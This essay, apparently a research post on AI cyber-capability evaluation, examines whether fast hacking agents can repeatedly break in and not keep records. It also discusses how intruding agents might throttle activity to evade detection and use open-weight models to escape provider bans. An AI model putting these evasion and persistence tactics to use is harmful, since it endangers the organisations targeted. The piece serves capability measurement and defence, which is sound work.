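Suppose a criminal wants a company's customer records, and an agent can find and copy them in 15 hours. When the agent finishes, its map of the network is less than a day old, and it may still have the original output from its failed attempts. Nobody has to explain the plan to a new session weeks later. The ShinyHunters affiliates had already completed some real thefts within hours.

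Fast break-ins could even replace memory in a longer operation. An attacker could start a fresh agent each week and have it break in again, instead of maintaining notes for four months. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 17 break-ins over 122 days would cost about $2,900. Each new agent would explore the network as it was that week, so it wouldn't start with out-of-date passwords or false explanations from an earlier session.

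That plan depends on the agent finding a way in every time. Zero Energy's 12 successful runs don't show that it could, because they were separate attempts on the same range and no defender learned from one run to the next. A company that discovered the first break-in would presumably fix the weakness, investigate the affected machines and watch for a second attempt. Even if it missed the first break-in, it would have another chance to notice the agent each time the agent explored the network again.

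Many organisations make re-entry easier than it should be, though. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence and lowering their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers who can rely on familiar weaknesses staying open have less need to preserve any one way in.

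### Why an intruder might still stay

An espionage group often wants information that doesn't exist yet. An agent that breaks into a ministry in March can copy every email up to that day within hours, but however fast the agent works, the group has to stay or come back to get the instructions that the minister will send to negotiators in June. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC says that AI is highly likely to make attackers in general faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

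Some intruders also work slowly on purpose. The illustrative agent could take 4,000 actions in a day, but a burst of unusual logins and file transfers may attract attention. If it limited itself to 100 actions a day, the same work would take 40 days. It would produce no more text, so its history would be no harder to store. But if the company replaced 5% of its passwords every day, only 13% of those the agent had copied on the first day would still work on the last day.

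A long stay also gives the defender many chances to notice the intruder. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing it on any given day, the intruder has a 29% chance of going unnoticed for 122 days. To have even odds of lasting that long, it would have to keep the daily risk below about 0.6%. An intruder that needs only a day can be much noisier and still have the same odds.

There is some evidence that models are improving more quickly at breaking in than at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol. These short challenges didn't measure how long either model would go unnoticed, but they suggest that Astra's advantage in attacking a network doesn't necessarily help it remain there undetected.

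*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested earlier systems on a set of ranges, some of which had decoys and defences on individual machines. The agents completed a fair share of the attacks, but they often triggered decoys and left warning signs. They also failed at chains of steps after the initial break-in, and their results varied between runs. The ranges date from June, before either Astra model, so those models might do better. Still, inconsistency is a bigger problem in a months-long operation, where an agent can lose its access through one mistake.

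An intruder may also have to wait for an opportunity. An administrator might log in to a particular machine only once a quarter, or a government might want access it can use in a future crisis. The agent has almost nothing to do in the meantime, and ordinary software can handle routine collection, as it did for GTG-20006.

An agent that spends most of its time waiting therefore doesn't need a large memory. Working one hour a week, it would do about 17 hours of work in 122 days, little more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. Its whole history might fit in one context window. The difficulty would be the history's age, because a note from the first week would be about four months old by the end.

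A fast agent might map the network again in a few hours, but it would still need its own record of things like which files it has already sent back to its operator and why the operator told it to leave one server alone. Speed therefore greatly reduces how much an espionage agent has to remember, but probably not to zero.

### Keeping access to a model

A long operation also needs a model that remains available. Anthropic's bans cut attackers off from Claude partway through their campaigns, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has downloaded it. A group could use the same copy for a year without facing a ban or an unexpected change to the model, though it would miss any improvements released in the meantime.

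AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model might match GPT-6.2 Astra's results between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the large jumps of 2026 on the same schedule. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on The Last Ones than the gap would suggest. Its runs there cost $1.19 per 100 million tokens.

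Attackers have started to do this. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the lower cost of recent attacks largely to widely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Such a group could keep its agent running for months without a provider watching, but the agent's notes would still go stale and the group would still risk detection every day.

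### What a test lasting months would have to measure

Evaluators usually end a test when the agent gains control, which was the goal in both The Last Ones and Zero Energy. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, uses a similar end point. It divides an attack into seven stages, the last of which is typically control of the victim's domain, the central system that manages accounts and machines. A ransomware group has nearly finished its attack by then, but most of a spy's time in the network may still be ahead.

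None of the ranges described here measures an intrusion that lasts for months. AISI says it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would test whether an agent can avoid discovery. That would be a large improvement, but a test in which an agent stayed hidden for 15 hours would still show little about the state of its notes in week ten.

Cost need not prevent a longer test. Running an agent continuously for 122 days would cost about $32,000 at the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and much less if the agent spent most of its time waiting. The evaluators could also speed up the clock, as Andon Labs does when it simulates a year of running a shop.

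The range would have to change between the agent's sessions. Simulated administrators could replace passwords and rebuild machines, simulated staff could produce new documents, and defenders could respond to what they noticed. Evaluators could then give one agent its full record, another only a list of what it had already stolen, and a third nothing, so that it had to break in again each time. If the third agent collected as much as the first and the defenders caught it no more often, that would show that an agent able to break in quickly can do without a record.
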